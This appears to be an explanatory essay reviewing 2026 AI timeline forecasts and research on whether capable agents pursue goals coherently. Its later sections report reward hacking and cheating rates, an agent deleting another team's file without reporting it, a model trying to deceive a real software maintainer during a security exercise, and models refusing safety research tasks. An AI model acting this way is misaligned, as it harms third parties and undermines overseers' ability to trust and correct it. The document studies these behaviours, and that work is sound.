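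On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. METR's two figures lead to about the same number, since 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. Research speed-up had been one of AI 2027's worst predictions in February, but by November it appeared to be five months ahead of the scenario. However, the February figure rested on direct estimates of uplift, while the November one comes from the pace of capability gains.

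The authors now forecast the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ a team of the best human researchers without AI. They all thought an SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo, who was the most confident of them, had given only a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

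Several extrapolations support this:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's research taste, extended in a straight line | July to September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Staff estimates of their own speed-up | mid-2028 |

The February 2027 date deserves the least weight. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was less than 4% in the AI Futures Model. Keeping only the few simulations that matched is reasonable if the model is sound and the world turned out to be unusual, but if the model is wrong, those simulations may be wrong about 2027 too. The forecasters looked for the cause of the failure but reached no firm conclusion, and they warned that they had published quickly and might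 have made errors.

### Google DeepMind and the sceptics

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), its capability index had risen at a steady pace even though AI wrote most of its production code, and people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes. Automating code therefore needn't accelerate a whole laboratory. This doesn't contradict METR's finding, because Anthropic may use AI differently or have better models for the purpose. DeepMind's position also seems less settled since the end of November, when Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its senior executives, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

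Some researchers had doubted the scenario's first step. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave much longer timelines on the Dwarkesh podcast. FutureSearch reports that when he was asked about the bottlenecks for coding agents, he answered, "Actually making it work." Since then agents have become good enough to do much of the coding at AI companies, so this doubt has weakened.

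Others expected a smaller speed-up from agents. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Lorica considers METR's central finding significant but notes that it may not apply to messier work, because much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

### Are confident short timelines justified?

In July 2025 the alignment researchers Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski debated this question on LessWrong, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* Demski was sympathetic to a picture like AI 2027's. Benson-Tilsen didn't rule out AGI within ten years, but he thought people lacked good grounds for confidence in it. In his view, language models might do well on many tests by drawing on what people had already worked out, yet still be unable to come up with new ideas.

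Models were weak agents at the time, which was consistent with either position. They may have lacked an ingredient that nobody knew how to supply, or they may have just needed more training. The second explanation has held up better, since time horizons have grown from a couple of hours to about a working week, mostly through more of the same kind of training. Weak agency on well-defined tasks is therefore no longer a good reason to expect a long wait.

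The argument about originality is also weaker now that AI systems have proved new theorems. In the August update, Halstead cited preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, again on tasks with checkable answers. Whether AI can learn continuously from experience, or learn from as little data as people need, is harder to assess. Kokotajlo himself took both limits seriously in December 2025, though he suspected that AI might automate research without either ability. No one has yet observed the step from a fast coder and experimenter to a system that can replace every researcher, so Benson-Tilsen's point about confidence still applies to it.

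### Responsiveness or instability

Kokotajlo's medians have gone out and come back, though the milestones are not identical:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's forecast | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 2027 | intelligence explosion |
| April 2025 | 2028 | intelligence explosion |
| December 2025 | late 2029 | AC |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | AC |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | AC |
| November 2026 | probably 2027 | SAR, a later milestone than AC |

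A forecaster who never revised their timelines during these two years would have ignored a lot of evidence. Kokotajlo had also said in advance what would shorten his, and he shortened them when horizons kept growing quickly, as a forecaster should.

The December 2025 move to later dates is harder to defend as a response to evidence, because it came mainly from fixing mistakes in the model. Those fixes changed the model's answer by up to five years, so it can't support precise dates. In the same update, Kokotajlo wrote that he expected his next revision to shorten his timelines because of private information. A forecaster who expects to revise in a known direction should already have done so, as with the Metaculus forecasters after Gato.

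The large swings are partly excusable given the stated uncertainty. In August, Lifland's 80% range for an AC ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so a two-year change in his median was small by comparison. The November revision was different because it followed a result that was very unlikely under the forecasters' model, and it depends heavily on the estimate that Anthropic's pace has risen to 2 times its old rate. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3. In that case, the same calculation gives a speedup from AI of 1.3^0.8 ≈ 1.23 times, which is within the range Greenblatt had expected before anyone saw METR's results. If the figure is 3, the speedup is 2.4 times, and even the new forecast may be too slow.

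## Whether more capable agents pursue goals more consistently

The milestones in the November 2026 forecasts describe what AI systems will be able to do, but the early predictions also concerned what goals they would pursue. Kokotajlo, for example, expected the systems he imagined in 2021 to be capable of deception, which is most dangerous in a system that keeps pursuing a goal nobody asked for.

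A long time horizon doesn't show that an agent pursues goals consistently. An agent that completes a week's worth of software repairs has to stick to one goal throughout, but a user supplied that goal, and another user could give the same agent the opposite goal an hour later. The horizon also doesn't measure how an agent fails. An agent that fails half of its week-long tasks might make a different mistake each time or keep doing the same unwanted thing.

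To test whether an agent's goal is stable, researchers have to change the circumstances, for example by rewording the instructions or moving the obstacles. An agent with a stable goal changes its actions but still pursues the same outcome. To show that the goal is the agent's own, researchers would also have to find the agent pursuing it across unrelated tasks without being instructed to, and ideally against instructions. This should rarely happen if the simulator view is right and goals come from the prompt.

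### The hot mess hypothesis

Many arguments about AI takeover assume that more capable agents pursue goals more coherently, so that a superintelligent system would direct everything it does towards one goal. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher, proposed a "hot mess" theory, under which agents usually become less consistent in what they pursue as they become more intelligent. He argued that acting only for one goal is a very strong constraint, which gets harder to satisfy as a system becomes more complex. People are the most intelligent animals, yet they often undermine their own plans. When language models misbehave, the cause is usually an accident of wording or random sampling, and almost never a rival goal.

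He tested the idea by surveying scientists he knew. Four of them listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous people and institutions. Five scientists then ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the entities that ranked higher for intelligence ranked lower for coherence.

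The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may not have been judging the same thing. Sohl-Dickstein also noted that people may see incoherence wherever they can't understand a plan. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but look less so because its reasons are harder to guess. He called the survey a pilot experiment.

Even if the theory is right, less coherent systems aren't necessarily weaker. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an entity's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. To take invented numbers, a system with a capability of 10 that applies 90% of it coherently has an effectiveness of 9, while one with a capability of 100 that applies 50% coherently has an effectiveness of 50.

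### How much of their ability models use

In their block-stacking experiments, Everitt and colleagues test the narrower question of how fully a model uses its abilities for a goal in its prompt. They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, 30 times for each combination of task and number of blocks. The blocks were 5 to 10 cm tall, and each measurement had a random error of about 10%. A model could remeasure a block any number of times. Averaging nine measurements cuts the typical error to a third, from 1 cm to about 0.3 cm for the tallest blocks.

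Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, the maximum height of a block. It then used the readings to build a poor pair of towers.

Being better at the parts of a task didn't make a model more goal-directed on the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement of blocks, but it did no better than the other models when it also had to work out the arrangement and cope with distractions.

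The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four main tasks, and in a similar order in a test where a tower collapsed and the model could either rebuild it or give up. This suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, but they were still worse than its measuring ability allowed.

Eight models are too few to show how goal-directedness changes with capability, and none of them was a reasoning model. The researchers tried some reasoning models, but these often made up the environment's replies. The models may also have skipped measurements because developers trained them to keep answers short and finish quickly. A model that stops measuring early for this reason is pursuing a different goal, and the test can't distinguish this from a lack of effort.

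*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examines an agent's internal activity as well as its behaviour. The agent coped well with changes to its environment that left the difficulty the same, but irrelevant cues that resembled goals could distract it. The researchers then used probes, small programs trained to read information from a network's internal activity, to look for information about the goal before and after the agent reasoned. A probe could in principle detect a goal that the agent's behaviour doesn't reveal, but only if researchers know what to look for.

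### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein later helped to test his theory on AI models directly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same question many times and divided their errors into two parts. Bias is the error in a model's average behaviour, as when it keeps choosing the same wrong answer. Variance is the scatter around that average. The measure of interest is the share of the error that comes from variance:

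error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose a model's code passes a test in 60% of attempts, and a pass scores 1. The average score is 0.6, which is 0.4 short of perfect, so bias² is 0.4² = 0.16. The variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The total error is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40, and error-incoherence is 0.24 / 0.40 = 60%.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge exams, software repairs and questions about AI safety. On every task, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

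Long reasoning usually means a hard question, so difficulty alone could explain why longer attempts are more incoherent. To check, the researchers compared the longer half of the attempts at each question with the shorter half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but the longer attempts were still substantially more incoherent.

Model size had a less consistent effect. In the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, larger models' errors were more coherent on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy.

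In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks ended up closer to that point, but their bias (systematic error) fell faster with size than their variance (inconsistency).

Averaging several answers reduces variance without changing bias. For example, if variance is 0.10 and bias² is 0.05, error-incoherence (the share of error due to variance) is 67%. Averaging ten independent answers cuts the variance to 0.01 and incoherence to 17%. The researchers confirmed this pattern with o4-mini, but noted that an agent can't average actions it can't undo. It could still compare several plans before acting, so a good scaffold might remove some of the variance.

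Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and that it is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

### What the critics said

The LessWrong reply *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that variance's share of a model's error is very weak evidence about its goals. By this measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost perfectly "incoherent", even though it hardly ever errs. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent.

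The coding example supports this objection, because error-incoherence for a single test always equals the pass rate. A model whose pass rate improves from 60% to 95% therefore becomes more incoherent by this measure. This effect could account for some of the apparent increase in incoherence with capability. It can't explain the difference between long and short attempts at the same question, which had similar accuracy, so that difference is the paper's strongest result.

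The reply also objects that the paper assumes there are no deceptive schemers, meaning systems that hide their goals until acting on them would be to their advantage. Such a system would answer exam questions correctly and so add nothing to the measured bias. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that their tasks had clear targets. They think bias could come to dominate where training rewards the wrong thing, as when agents learn to satisfy an automatic check instead of doing the work.

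### Cheating by the agents of 2026

The security company Gray Swan measures this kind of cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. Its test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). The results below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Faisal's article and InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

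| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The agent pursued its assigned goal but ignored a limit that any colleague would have taken for granted. Its behavior can be explained without assuming that it had a goal of its own.

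Some of the most capable models cheated least, so more capable agents don't inevitably cheat more. Training presumably explains much of the variation between models, though a capable model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Twenty-five scenarios are too few to draw strong conclusions from the gap between 0.8% and 1.1%.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that small cheats predict worse conduct when more is at stake. InternetUA cites an Anthropic study from August that partly supports this, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour elsewhere. If this holds generally, a habit learned on one kind of task can spread to others, which is a step towards a stable disposition.

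Cheating also depends heavily on what an agent has just seen. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams with a shared record of submissions and were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. With an empty record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, while 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat did so.

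The effect carried over to new work. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record. A stable goal would also persist across tasks, but for many of these agents the cheating began with an example in their input. If they had a fixed desire for high scores, their cheating would depend less on what teammates had done.

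### An agent that went too far

The UK AI Security Institute has found models cheating in its own security evaluations. It counts any action that leaves the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule as cheating. It didn't prompt any model to cheat, and it treats its rates as lower bounds because its monitor can miss cases. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol would raise concerns about prohibited actions and then take them anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview would recognise the rules but make exceptions for itself.

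A more serious case came in July 2026, when UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise with live internet access. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that in the worst run, the agent tried to trick the maintainer of a real software project into accepting a harmful change. The attempt failed and caused no damage. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

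The agent was working on the task it had received, but Semafor points out that it broke Anthropic's rules for the model, under which Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive". The goal in its prompt had overridden values that training was supposed to make permanent.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar behaviour, though less prominently.

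This conduct doesn't fit either expectation neatly. In the worst run, the agent took a series of steps towards one outcome, but its behavior was inconsistent across runs, so the error-incoherence formula would make it look like a hot mess. If a run scores 1 when the agent stays within its limits, 34 good runs out of 43 give an incoherence of 79%. That doesn't reassure the maintainer, because unpredictable failures can still be purposeful while they last. The Decoder reports the institute's warning that the consequences of such failures could grow with capability even if their rate doesn't.

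### Assigned goals and goals of one's own

In another study from the institute, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues looked for goals that nobody had assigned by testing whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed cases of sabotage. Two Claude models often refused safety-related tasks, which suggests that training had given them preferences that no user had asked for. But they refused openly, while the frightening scenarios involve a system that appears to cooperate. A model that hid its aims would also pass the test if it recognised that it was being tested.

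This evidence tests the 2021 forecasts mostly on goals that agents were assigned. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that language models in larger systems, trained with RL, would pursue goals and be capable of deception. His prediction of simple, visible misbehaviour fits the deleted file better than an agent that lies to a stranger. None of these experiments shows an agent carrying a secret goal from one task to the next, and most of them couldn't have detected one.
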